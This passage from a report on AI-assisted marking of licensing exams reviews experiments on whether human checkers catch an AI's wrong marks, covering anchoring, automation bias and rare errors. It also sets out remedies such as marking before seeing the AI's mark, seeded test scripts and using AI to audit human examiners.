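Universities have a similar worry about written comments. Naomi Winstone, a professor of educational psychology at the University of Surrey, spoke of a risk to "the craft of feedback" in Times Higher Education's *Academics risk ‘losing craft of feedback’ if outsourced to AI*.

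These are warnings rather than measured effects, but an exam body can protect itself fairly cheaply by having examiners mark some scripts without AI. If they marked 10% of the 100,000 scripts in the invented exam this way, the saving from full checking would fall only from 31% to 28%. If the AI marked the same scripts separately, the body could also compare the two sets of marks to monitor the AI's accuracy.

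## Do human checkers catch the AI's wrong marks?

Human checkers catch some of the AI's wrong marks. In the closest experiments, reviewers corrected most obvious errors but far fewer subtle ones, and they often changed a wrong mark by too little. None of these experiments took place in a live licensing exam, so a professional body cannot use them to predict its own catch rate (the share of the AI's serious marking errors that checkers correct).

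A checker might miss an error for three reasons. Seeing an existing mark shifts the checker's own judgement towards it, whoever gave it (anchoring). The checker may also examine a mark less closely because it came from a machine (automation bias), or stop looking for errors after rarely finding any. An exam body needs to know which of these is causing the missed errors. If it is anchoring, for example, checkers would also defer to a colleague's marks, so the problem is not specific to AI.

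### The pull of a mark already on the page

Exam boards studied anchoring long before they had AI, because they wanted to know whether a second examiner should see the first one's marks. In an early test by Roger Murphy, summarised in AQA's *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, two senior examiners re-marked 200 scripts, half of which still had the original marks and comments. The new marks differed from the old ones by 2.74 on average when the examiners could see the old marks, and by 5.51 when they could not, according to Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015).

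Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, made the same comparison with 200 scripts from each of two GCSE exams. Two experienced examiners in each subject marked half their scripts with the original marks visible and half without.

| Exam | Original marks | Gave the same mark | Average gap | Average change from the original mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
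| Classical Greek (60 marks) | Hidden | 17% | 1.97 | +0.21 |
| Classical Greek (60 marks) | Visible | 50% | 0.67 | +0.37 |
| English (40 marks) | Hidden | 3% | 5.64 | +3.23 |
| English (40 marks) | Visible | 36% | 1.84 | +0.65 |

The last column for English is the most worrying for AI marking. The examiners gave about three marks more than the original examiners when they could not see the original marks, but only 0.65 more when they could. If an AI were consistently three marks too harsh, checkers who saw its marks might leave most of the error uncorrected.

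Seeing the marks did not make the examiners any faster. They marked five or six scripts an hour either way.

Vidal Rodeiro points out that the examiners may also agree more closely because the first examiner's comments draw attention to something in the answer that the second would have missed. Agreement between two examiners cannot show whether the second was persuaded for good reasons, so a better test compares their marks with an independent standard.

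Fearnley (2005), in *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE*, compared examiners' marks with those of a senior examiner who had worked independently. When the second examiner in a pair marked without seeing the first one's marks, the pair's average was 0.6 marks closer to the senior examiner's mark than a single examiner's mark was, in both English and business studies. When the second examiner could see the first one's marks, the gain was 0.4 marks in English and zero in business studies. These differences are small on papers worth 54 and 55 marks, and different examiners took part in the two conditions.

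In Ofqual's own experiment, however, reviewers who could see a script's original marks came closer to the estimated correct mark than examiners who re-marked the script blind and alone. The experiment involved 32 examiners and scripts from three exam papers whose results schools had challenged in 2014. The researchers estimated each script's correct mark by averaging several blind re-marks. This should have favoured the blind examiners, because their own marks were part of the average, so the result is quite strong. Only a more expensive method, in which two people marked blind and then agreed on a mark, did better.

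These results can be reconciled by considering the kind of errors the first marker makes. A reviewer who sees the first mark is drawn towards it, so the final mark combines two judgements. If the first marker's errors are random, this works rather like averaging, and some of the errors cancel. But if the first marker is consistently wrong, as an AI is more likely to be, the reviewer is drawn towards the same error on every script.

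### Do people defer more to a machine?

To find out whether people treat an AI's mark differently from a colleague's, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in a subject they taught, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right and which were wrong. The mark was always wrong, and two things varied at random:

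- **Who had supposedly given it.** The survey told some teachers that a colleague had marked the work, and others that an AI system had.
- **The direction of the error.** In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the generous version, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2.

The teachers then gave the mark they thought the work deserved. No AI took part; the researchers devised the errors themselves and checked that GPT-4o made similar ones.

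The main result is the average gap between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, human label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

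Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they believed it came from an AI. The paper's headline figure is that the AI label made the gap 22% larger, based on a difference of 0.30 after adjusting for teachers' subject, location and personal characteristics. The raw averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%.

For generous marks, the AI label made no statistically significant difference. It may still have had an effect, because the confidence interval includes an increase of 0.41, which would be larger than the effect on harsh marks. However, Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together and found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and generous marks.

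The AI label explains only a small part of the error that teachers left uncorrected. When a mark was too harsh, they closed about 54% of the three-point gap if they thought a colleague had given the mark, and 47% if they thought an AI had. When a mark was too generous, they closed 36% under the human label and 40% under the AI label.

For a licensing body, the generous marks matter most. After teachers had checked the marks, the generous ones were still further from the fair value than the harsh ones, under both labels. The teachers may have disliked giving a student 2 out of 10, which would be less of a problem with anonymous adult candidates.

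### Why did the label matter, and for whom?

After giving their mark, the teachers rated the supposed first marker on five qualities, including ability, fairness and responsibility. In the harsh version, perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the AI label's effect, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. In the generous version, teachers rated the AI lower than a colleague on all five qualities, and lower ratings were associated with fuller correction.

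This is weak evidence about what teachers were thinking when they marked, because someone who had just left a harsh mark in place might rate the marker as competent to justify it. The paper is also inconsistent, reporting that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions but that the AI label raised perceived ability in the harsh version.

The teachers did not seem enthusiastic about AI. On a scale from −5 to +5, their willingness to let AI grade work averaged −1.03, and their rating of whether this would be ethical averaged −1.33. Disliking AI marking does not seem to stop people from deferring to an AI's mark.

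The effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated their own technological skills highly. In each of these groups, the AI label widened the gap by 0.44 to 0.53 points. Among older teachers, science teachers and those less confident with technology, the effect was small and could have been zero. But some groups' confidence intervals overlap and the researchers advise caution, so this evidence does not justify an exam body choosing its checkers by age.

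Monash University's press release about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, leaves out the result for generous marks, so its headline overstates the findings.

### How far does the Greek result carry over to an exam?

The teachers had an easier task than a real checker. They could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers on the list, whereas an examiner has to read an answer and decide what it deserves. Harder judgements might make checkers rely on the AI more or think more carefully. Each teacher also reviewed only one script, in a survey that typically took about seven minutes, so the experiment did not test for habits that develop over hundreds of scripts.

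No group of teachers marked the work without a suggested mark, so we can't tell how much of the gap under the human label came from anchoring. Some teachers might have given the work 7 instead of 8 anyway. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali have registered a new trial that includes teachers who grade without AI (*Teacher Biases and AI*, 2026).

The same average gap can also come from different catch rates. If half the teachers had corrected a harsh mark of 5 to 8 and the other half had left it alone, the average gap would be 1.5, the same as if every teacher had changed the mark to 6.5. If a final mark within one of 8 counts as a catch, the catch rate would be 50% in the first case and zero in the second.

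Finally, the comparison between harsh and generous marks may not have been part of the original plan. The experiment's public registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), described 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, and did not mention harsh and generous versions. The result for harsh marks would be more convincing if another team replicated it with real scripts.

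### Experts judging against a threshold

A medical experiment comes closer to an examiner's decision at the pass mark. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The specialists first worked without AI, then estimated the same images again at least two weeks later with an image-recognition model's estimate on the screen. The model was a real AI, though not an LLM, and it was highly accurate on only about half the images.

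The researchers measured anchoring and automation bias separately. For anchoring, they estimated how closely the specialists' final estimates followed the AI's. When the AI's estimate was 10 percentage points higher, the specialist's final estimate was 4.4 points higher on average. The specialist's own earlier estimate had only slightly more influence, with the same 10-point difference raising the final estimate by 5.5 points.

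To measure automation bias, the researchers counted how often wrong AI advice turned a specialist's correct judgement into a wrong one. A judgement was correct if it put the sample on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a type of DNA test. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%. This figure understates the risk, because the 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right or the specialist had already been wrong. In 29 other cases, correct advice led the specialist to correct a wrong judgement.

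Without a time limit, the average error in the specialists' estimates still fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had the AI's help. But that help led them to change more decisions about the threshold from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In a licensing exam, checkers' marks could likewise move closer to the reference marks on average while more borderline candidates got the wrong result.

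The specialists had only ten seconds for half the images. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement just as often under this limit, 19 times out of 280, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without the limit. The AI's figure also had more influence when time was limited. Specialists with more experience relied on it less. Examiners who are paid by the script and work to a deadline face a different kind of pressure, but it could also make them rely more on the AI's marks.

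The experiment cannot show how much of this was deference to a machine, because nobody received the same advice from a human colleague. The specialists also never repeated the task without AI. Some of the 38 judgements might have changed anyway, since people often give a slightly different estimate when they repeat a task.

### Which errors do people miss?

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) show in *Bias in the Loop* how much the catch rate depends on the kind of error. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The screen labelled each figure as AI-supplied, but the researchers had chosen them all. Each worker checked ten figures, and the results come from the last seven, four of which were wrong.

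| What was wrong with the figure | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A correct number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A number that broke the rules for what to include | 31% |

Workers could find the first two kinds of error by comparing the figure with the table. To find the third, they had to understand the rules, which were on the screen throughout. In a law exam, a checker would probably notice that the AI had added up a candidate's marks wrongly, but might miss that it had given credit for advice based on a misunderstanding of the law. Solicitors checking answers in their own field should do better than online workers on an unfamiliar task, but they may well still miss hard errors more often than easy ones.

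The workers' accuracy also varied with their opinions of AI. About 1,200 of them had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier in a supposedly unrelated survey. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more of the wrong figures. The sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more figures that were right. This fits the Greek finding about technologically confident teachers. Neither study assigned attitudes at random, so something else about the enthusiasts could explain their results.

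Half the workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they said one was wrong. They rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors but also made fewer unnecessary changes. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, at 68% and 66%. Exam checkers face similar extra work if they have to choose and justify a new mark each time they disagree with the AI, but can accept its mark with one click.

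Beck and colleagues offered half the workers a 75p bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, but it had no clear effect. The bonus may have been too small, or the workers may already have been trying their best.

### When errors are rare

Errors were common in all these experiments. Every teacher in the Greek study saw a wrong mark, and more than half of the figures that counted in the greenhouse-gas task were wrong. By contrast, a good AI might make a serious marking error on only one answer in fifty, and a checker who has accepted forty marks in a row may not look very hard at the next.

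The best evidence on whether people catch rare errors comes from studies of visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for a tool among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the screens contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Experts at work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans that showed cancer and 50 that did not to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancer is rare in screening, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cases. When radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

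Marking involves reading and judgement rather than searching an image, so the drop could be smaller or larger. But the finding suggests that a trial with many wrong marks will make checkers look more vigilant than they would be in a live exam.

Checkers can miss rare errors even if they stay alert. Suppose a checker doubts 60% of seriously wrong marks and 10% of acceptable ones. The table shows how often those doubts would be correct with two different AIs.

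| Seriously wrong marks per 100 | Wrong marks the checker doubts | Acceptable marks the checker doubts | Chance that a doubted mark is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 9.8 | 11% |

A checker who doubts a mark is usually right to change it with the weaker AI, but with the better AI about eight in nine doubts are false alarms. A checker who learns this from experience may start to ignore such doubts, which would leave every serious error in place. Reading the answer again would be safer than either changing the mark or accepting it, but it takes time.

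Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and this did not affect how well workers checked the remaining seven. This is a small piece of evidence that people don't quickly become less careful, but three correct figures are a very short run compared with a day's marking.

### Checkers also reject marks that are right

An exam body could raise the catch rate by telling checkers to distrust the AI, but the checkers would then change more marks that were already acceptable. Some of these changes would be wrong overrides, which turn an acceptable mark into a serious marking error.

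People do reject correct machine output. In the greenhouse-gas task, only 21% of workers accepted a figure that looked wrong but was right under a technical rule. The pathology specialists were also often reluctant to follow the AI when it contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the AI was right. The Greek experiment could not detect this problem because every suggested mark was wrong, so a teacher who distrusted all marks would have done very well.

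The AI's influence can also be helpful. It led to the correction of 29 threshold judgements in the pathology experiment, and Ofqual's reviewers, who could see the original marks, did better than examiners who re-marked alone. An AI may detect a relevant point on the last page of a long answer that a tired examiner has missed. A fair test of checking must therefore include acceptable marks as well as wrong ones, and count both the errors that checkers correct and those they introduce.

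### Why the remaining errors are harder to find

As an AI improves, the final marks can become more accurate even though checkers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an AI marks 10,000 answers and makes 100 obvious serious errors and 100 that a checker can spot only by understanding the subject. A newer model makes 10 obvious errors and 80 subtle ones. Suppose also that checkers catch 82% of the obvious errors and 31% of the subtle ones, the rates at which the online workers caught misspelt numbers and broken rules respectively. They would catch 113 of the older model's 200 errors, leaving 87, and about 33 of the newer model's 90, leaving about 57.

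| | Older AI | Newer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors before checking | 200 | 90 |
| Catch rate | 57% | 37% |
| Serious errors left | 87 | 57 |
| Share of these that are subtle | 79% | 97% |
| Answers to re-read at random to find one error | About 115 | About 175 |

The newer AI is better for candidates, because fewer of them end up with a seriously wrong mark. But the catch rate falls by a third even though the checkers are just as careful, because the newer AI no longer makes the errors that were easy to catch. If checkers also become less careful because errors are rarer, the catch rate will fall further. An exam body therefore cannot assume that a catch rate measured with one model will hold for the next.

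Disagreements between checkers and the AI are a poor guide to the errors that remain. In Vidal Rodeiro's study, a principal examiner was to settle any difference of more than four marks in English. This was needed for 103 of the 200 scripts when experienced examiners could not see the original marks, but for only 23 when they could. An exam body that saw such a fall after introducing AI might conclude that its marking had improved, when its checkers had only become more likely to agree with the marks they were shown. It could tell the difference by having examiners mark a random sample without seeing the AI's marks.

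## What makes human checking more reliable?

An exam body can change when checkers see the AI's mark, what else they see, how much they check and how it tests them. Researchers have tried most of these changes only outside exam marking, so an exam body would need to test any change on its own checkers, using scripts with known AI errors.

### Marking before seeing the AI's mark

The checker reads the answer and records a mark before seeing the AI's mark. The checker can then keep or revise the first mark, and the system stores both the first and final marks. This mainly addresses anchoring, because the checker forms a judgement before the AI's mark can influence it. It also discourages checkers from accepting marks without reading the answers.

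A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before they accept advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, reviews the evidence and reports that such steps have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, at least in one-off decisions. But in an experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients (n = 373), three different forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They worked particularly badly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

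The closest test in marking is *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024). Ten trainee teachers and five experienced teachers in China marked 50 English essays alone. They then saw an AI's scores, confidence and explanations, and could revise their marks. The trainees' average weighted kappa with the reference marks rose from 0.53 to 0.66. The experienced teachers' average rose from 0.71 to 0.77, above the AI's own 0.73, but this rise could have been due to chance.

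The experiment had no group that saw the AI's scores before marking, so it cannot show that the order of marking and seeing the scores made a difference. All participants also looked at each essay a second time, which might have improved their marks even without the AI. The paper doesn't report how often a wrong AI score led a participant to change an accurate mark to a less accurate one.

In the University of Michigan trial of FeedbackWriter, a tool that ran GPT-4o, the teaching assistants said in interviews that they chose to make their own judgement before consulting the AI's as a second opinion. For each criterion, the tool highlighted the relevant sentences in the essay, judged whether the student had met the criterion and suggested a comment. Some assistants said it caught student mistakes they had missed.

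The trial, which ran in early 2025, did not compare this order with any other, and it measured feedback and revisions, not marking errors. According to *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, students' revised essays scored about five percentage points higher when their assistant had used the AI. But GPT-4o assigned those scores, following the same process as the tool, and the students did no better on a later test of what they had learned.

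Marking a script before seeing the AI's mark takes a checker a lot of time. In the invented exam used earlier, where marking takes 10 minutes and checking takes 6, a checker who marks first needs at least 10 minutes, so there is no saving. An exam body could instead require this for a random 10% of scripts, which would raise the average time per script from 6 minutes to 6.4. It could also use the checkers' first marks on those scripts to measure how far the AI's marks differ from those of people who have not seen them.

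### Showing evidence but no mark

The AI could point to the passages that relate to each criterion and leave the examiner to decide the mark. The examiner would then have no suggested mark to anchor on, and may find the relevant parts of a long answer more quickly. But if the AI overlooks a passage, the examiner may overlook it too.

This idea resembles a proposal called Evaluative AI, in which a system gives evidence for and against each possible conclusion without recommending one. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, describes the proposal and cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when the answers listed sources. Participants still saw the AI's answers, so the experiment did not test the effect of withholding them.

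FeedbackWriter showed its judgement as well as the highlighted sentences, so it did not test this design either. The assistants found the highlights useful for locating evidence. They corrected a highlight's position only 11 times in 703 essays, but this is weak evidence that the highlights were accurate, because the assistants saw no point in fixing one once they had made their decision.

An exam body cannot assume that this design saves time until someone has tested it in marking. The examiner still has to choose every mark, and a careful examiner will read the whole answer.

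### Do the AI's reasons help?

Many AI markers give a written justification for each mark. This should help checkers spot mistakes, but it can also make a wrong mark more convincing.

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 47 trained tutors and 48 lay participants to decide whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort rather than ability. Each person made 20 decisions with each of five screens. Four of the screens showed GPT-4's label of the praise as effective or not, and the researchers chose the items so that 16 of the 20 labels were right.

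In the table, the first figure in each cell is for tutors and the second for lay participants.

| What the screen showed | Correct decisions | Seconds per decision | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% / 71% | 6.7 / 7.2 | 52% / 54% | 25% / 22% |
| AI label | 70% / 74% | 5.9 / 6.9 | 66% / 76% | 21% / 13% |
| Label and written reasoning | 73% / 75% | 10.3 / 11.9 | 75% / 80% | 16% / 12% |
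| Label and highlighted text | 71% / 76% | 11.1 / 12.6 | 65% / 79% | 20% / 10% |
| Label, reasoning and highlighting | 73% / 77% | 11.9 / 12.1 | 72% / 84% | 16% / 8% |

Written reasoning made tutors more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They caught 34% of the wrong labels when they saw only the AI's label, but 25% when they also saw its reasoning. Highlighting had no significant effect on over-reliance (following a wrong label) or under-reliance (rejecting a right one). Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both made decisions much slower. No group was as accurate as the AI alone, which would have scored 80%.

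Lay participants followed the AI more than tutors did. They missed more of its errors but did better overall, because the AI was usually right. The tutors were 22 years old on average, so they don't represent senior solicitors or doctors well. The task was also much quicker than marking a professional exam, and participants had only four wrong labels to catch on each screen.

Explanations may work better when they are easy to verify. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. If an AI justifies a mark by saying that the candidate cited the correct statute in the second paragraph, a checker can confirm this in seconds, but checking a claim that the advice was well judged means assessing the candidate's whole letter. An exam body could therefore ask the AI to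 quote the words that earned each mark and to leave out general praise.

A larger experiment should provide more direct evidence on marking. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a registered trial with about 1,500 schoolteachers. For each short piece of student work, a teacher sees either no AI suggestion, an AI grade alone, or an AI grade with some context and a one-sentence rationale. Some of the AI grades are deliberately wrong, so the trial can test whether a rationale helps teachers tell good suggestions from bad ones.

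The trial was due to end in January 2026, but its registry entry, last updated in October 2025, lists no results. The same team's June 2026 paper on why experts miss AI errors does not report the trial either. In that paper, the team suggests varying the AI's explanations in future experiments.

### Giving a reason for accepting a mark

If checkers must give a reason both when they accept the AI's mark and when they change it, they will find it harder to accept marks out of habit. Disagreeing will also no longer take more effort than agreeing. In the greenhouse-gas experiment by Beck and colleagues, people missed more errors when disagreeing took extra effort.

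*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to consider why it might be wrong. Stricter steps of this kind led to better decisions, but people found them less pleasant to use. None of this evidence comes from marking.

If checkers take 30 seconds to write each reason, a six-minute check takes about 8% longer, and 10,000 checks take another 83 hours. Checkers may also start pasting the same phrase every time. They could instead select the sentence that supports the mark, which would be harder to fake and might take no longer.

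A simpler option is to leave the final mark blank, so that the checker has to type it even when agreeing with the AI. FeedbackWriter similarly left its comment boxes blank to discourage over-reliance, but the trial did not test the effect of the blank boxes alone.

Making it easier for checkers to disagree with the AI could also lead them to override more correct marks, so an exam body needs to measure wrong overrides as well as missed errors.

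### Limits on workload

Shorter sessions and lower daily quotas should reduce the number of errors that checkers miss because they are tired, rushed or no longer expect to find any. These changes do little to reduce anchoring, which can affect a checker on the first script of the day.

Limiting how many hours a day each person checks does not have to increase total checking time, but the exam body needs more checkers or a longer marking period. Suppose 50 people have to check 10,000 scripts at six minutes each. That is 20 hours per person, which takes two and a half days at eight hours a day, or five days with a limit of four hours a day.

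None of the studies here establishes how many scripts a person can safely check in a day. An exam body could find out by comparing how many planted errors its checkers catch early and late in a session.

Setting a minimum time per script is a weaker safeguard. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between the time people spent on the task and their accuracy. After the researchers allowed for differences such as age and attitudes to AI, slower workers did catch more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. A checker can also leave a script open without reading it.

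### Training with feedback on missed errors

Some checkers miss errors because they do not know where the AI tends to go wrong. Training could address this by having them check AI-marked practice scripts, then showing them which errors they missed and why those marks were wrong. This would be like standardisation, except that checkers would practise judging the AI's marks rather than awarding their own.

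Thirty practice scripts at six minutes each would take three hours per checker, plus time for feedback. The practice set should include plenty of acceptable marks, or checkers may learn to reject more marks whether or not they are acceptable. The exam body would also have to update the set whenever a new model makes different kinds of error.

Goulas and colleagues recommend training teachers to recognise AI errors, but their experiment did not test such training. In August 2026, Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) still listed future projects on simple, low-cost ways to change how teachers use AI.

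The closest evidence comes from a test of a warning, not of training. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples with help from an AI that made mistakes. Afterwards, 93% of those warned that AI can be wrong said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others. This measures what people reported noticing, which may differ from what they corrected. Such a warning also doesn't teach a checker to recognise a subtle misreading of the law.

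### Testing checkers with known AI errors

Exam boards already use seeded scripts to test markers. To test checkers, an exam body can attach an AI mark to each seed:

1. Senior examiners agree reference marks for a set of real answers.
2. The exam body selects some answers that the AI marked seriously wrong and others that it marked acceptably.
3. It adds copies of these answers, with the AI's marks, to checkers' workloads without saying which they are.
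4. It counts an error as caught only if the checker's final mark is within tolerance of the reference mark. Changing the mark by too little does not count.

The marks that checkers give to these copies do not affect any candidate's result. The acceptable marks show how often checkers make wrong overrides.

Seeding is mainly useful for showing whether the other remedies work. For example, an exam body could randomly choose half its checkers to use a new screen, then compare the two groups' results on the same seeded scripts. Seeding does not itself remove any cause of missed errors, although checkers may concentrate more if they know that some scripts are tests.

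According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 ratings were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. An exam body could plant wrong AI marks in the same way to test whether its senior examiners correct more of them than new ones do.

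**How precise is a catch rate?** Suppose checkers correct 30 of 50 seeded errors. The catch rate is 60%, but another 50 seeds would probably give a slightly different result. One standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval is:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the catch rate (0.6), *n* is the number of seeded errors (50) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.593 ± 0.131, or about 46% to 72%. If the AI makes 200 serious errors in the exam, checkers might leave between 56 and 108 uncorrected.

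With 200 seeds and the same catch rate, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%. With 10 seeds it runs from 31% to 83%, so a small professional body can learn something about its checkers as a group but very little about each person. The formula also assumes that results are independent, so the true uncertainty is greater if a few people check all the seeds.

The seeds also need to resemble the AI's real errors. Suppose that, of the 50 seeds, checkers caught 22 of the 25 obvious errors and 8 of the 25 subtle ones. If 90% of the AI's real errors are subtle, checkers would catch about 38% of errors in the exam, not 60%. The best seeds are therefore errors that the current model made on recent answers, mixed in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

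Seeding too many errors can distort the result, because people find errors more easily when they are common. If the AI gets 2% of marks seriously wrong, adding 50 seeded errors to 1,000 answers raises the error rate that checkers see to nearly 7%. Adding the same 50 to 10,000 answers raises it only to about 2.5%.

Checking 50 seeded scripts at six minutes each takes only five hours. Senior examiners need longer to agree the reference marks, but an exam body that already seeds scripts to test its markers could reuse some of those scripts.

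### Why override rates can mislead

How often checkers change the AI's marks doesn't show whether they changed the right ones. An exam body may still prefer to report this figure because its system records it automatically.

Suppose an AI marks 1,000 answers and makes 50 serious errors. Two teams separately check all the answers, and each changes 50 marks. For simplicity, assume that every change to a seriously wrong mark corrects it, and every change to an acceptable mark makes it seriously wrong.

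| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| AI errors corrected | 45 | 10 |
| Acceptable marks made seriously wrong | 5 | 40 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 20% |
| Serious errors in the final marks | 10 | 80 |

Team A removes most of the errors. Team B leaves more than there would have been without any checking.

The Michigan assistants changed 11.3% of FeedbackWriter's judgements about whether students had met a criterion. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* says this shows the importance of human oversight. The changes show that the assistants were willing to disagree with the AI, but the trial did not check whether the changes were right.

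In a separate test in the same study, an expert disagreed with about 15% of GPT-4o's judgements on 60 essays, which allows a rough estimate of how many of the AI's errors the assistants caught. If the AI was wrong that often throughout the trial, and every change the assistants made was right, they caught at most 73% of its errors. If they mostly changed judgements that were already right, they caught very few.

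A change in the override rate is also hard to interpret. The assistants changed about 4.6 of the AI's judgements per essay on the first assignment and 0.7 on the second. The researchers attribute the drop to clearer criteria making the AI more accurate. But the two groups of assistants swapped conditions between the assignments, so different people used the tool on the second, and they may have been less inclined to disagree with it.

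Seeded errors can help distinguish between these explanations. If checkers override fewer marks but still catch as many seeded errors of similar difficulty, the AI has probably improved. If they also catch fewer seeded errors, they have probably become less careful.

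## Is it safer for people to mark first and the AI to audit them?

A checker who sees the AI's mark first tends to be drawn towards it. An AI audit avoids this because examiners mark every answer unaided, and the exam body uses the AI's marks only to choose which answers to check again. Whether this leaves fewer seriously wrong marks depends largely on how often the AI repeats the examiners' mistakes. Auditing costs more than having people check AI marks, because examiners still do all the marking.

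### How an AI audit works

1. An examiner marks the answer in the usual way, without seeing an AI mark.
2. The AI marks the same answer without the examiner's mark.
3. Software compares the two marks. If the gap is within an agreed limit, the examiner's mark stands.
4. If the gap is larger, the software flags the answer and a senior examiner decides the mark.
5. The exam body also compares the two sets of marks across each examiner's whole workload, to find examiners who are unusually harsh or generous, or who have changed over time.

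Comparing the marker's score with the AI's should catch slips that the AI is unlikely to repeat, such as typing 1 instead of 11 or overlooking the last page of an answer, and many errors caused by tiredness. Williamson suggests that a large enough gap between the two scores could lead to a second look at the answer and further standardisation training for the marker.

The fifth step can reveal errors too small to notice in one answer. Suppose the gap between an examiner's mark and the AI's has a standard deviation of 2 marks. The uncertainty in that examiner's average gap is:

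standard error = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ √(number of answers)

If marks on a question have a standard deviation of 2, an examiner's average over 100 answers is uncertain by 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2 marks. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain an average that is a full mark below colleagues' averages on the same question. Seeded scripts give less information, because a board that seeds one answer in twenty has only five seeds among those 100. Even if the gaps between the examiner's marks and the agreed marks on seeds had a standard deviation of only 1.5, the average gap would be uncertain by about 0.7 marks. The comparison between examiners is fair only if the software assigns answers at random.

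An AI that is too generous to everyone can still reveal a harsh examiner, because its generosity affects the comparison with every examiner equally. But its generosity makes checks on single answers unreliable. Suppose an answer deserves 10 marks, the AI gives it 12, and the software refers an answer to a senior examiner when the examiner's mark differs from the AI's by more than 2. An examiner who gives 7 and an examiner who gives 13 are both wrong by 3 marks. The software refers the 7, which is 5 marks below the AI's mark, but accepts the 13, which is only 1 mark above it.

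In a licensing exam, this would not correct the errors that help weak candidates pass. The exam body can subtract the average excess from the AI's marks before comparing marks, but the right correction may differ between groups of candidates, as it would for ETS's older system, e-rater. Williamson recommends monitoring whether large gaps are more common for particular groups.

### ETS's use of e-rater as a check

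ETS has used e-rater to audit human marks on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for postgraduate study. Candidates write two essays, one about an issue and one about an argument. ETS trained e-rater on thousands of essays that people had marked.

*E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005) explains why using the software to check human marks seemed a good compromise. Critics feared that it would give high scores to well-written nonsense and low scores to brilliant but unconventional essays. If the software can only trigger a second opinion, neither mistake directly affects the result.

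Bridgeman tested the idea on 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing section twice. Bridgeman tried several ways of scoring one sitting to see which came closest to each person's result from the other, a score based on at least four human marks.

| Who scored each essay | Within half a point | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One person, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% | 93.9% |
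| Two people | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One person's score combined with e-rater's | 77.7% | 94.2% |

The check needed a second person only about 15% of the time, but on the half-point measure it gave about 70% of the improvement that having a second person mark every essay would have given.

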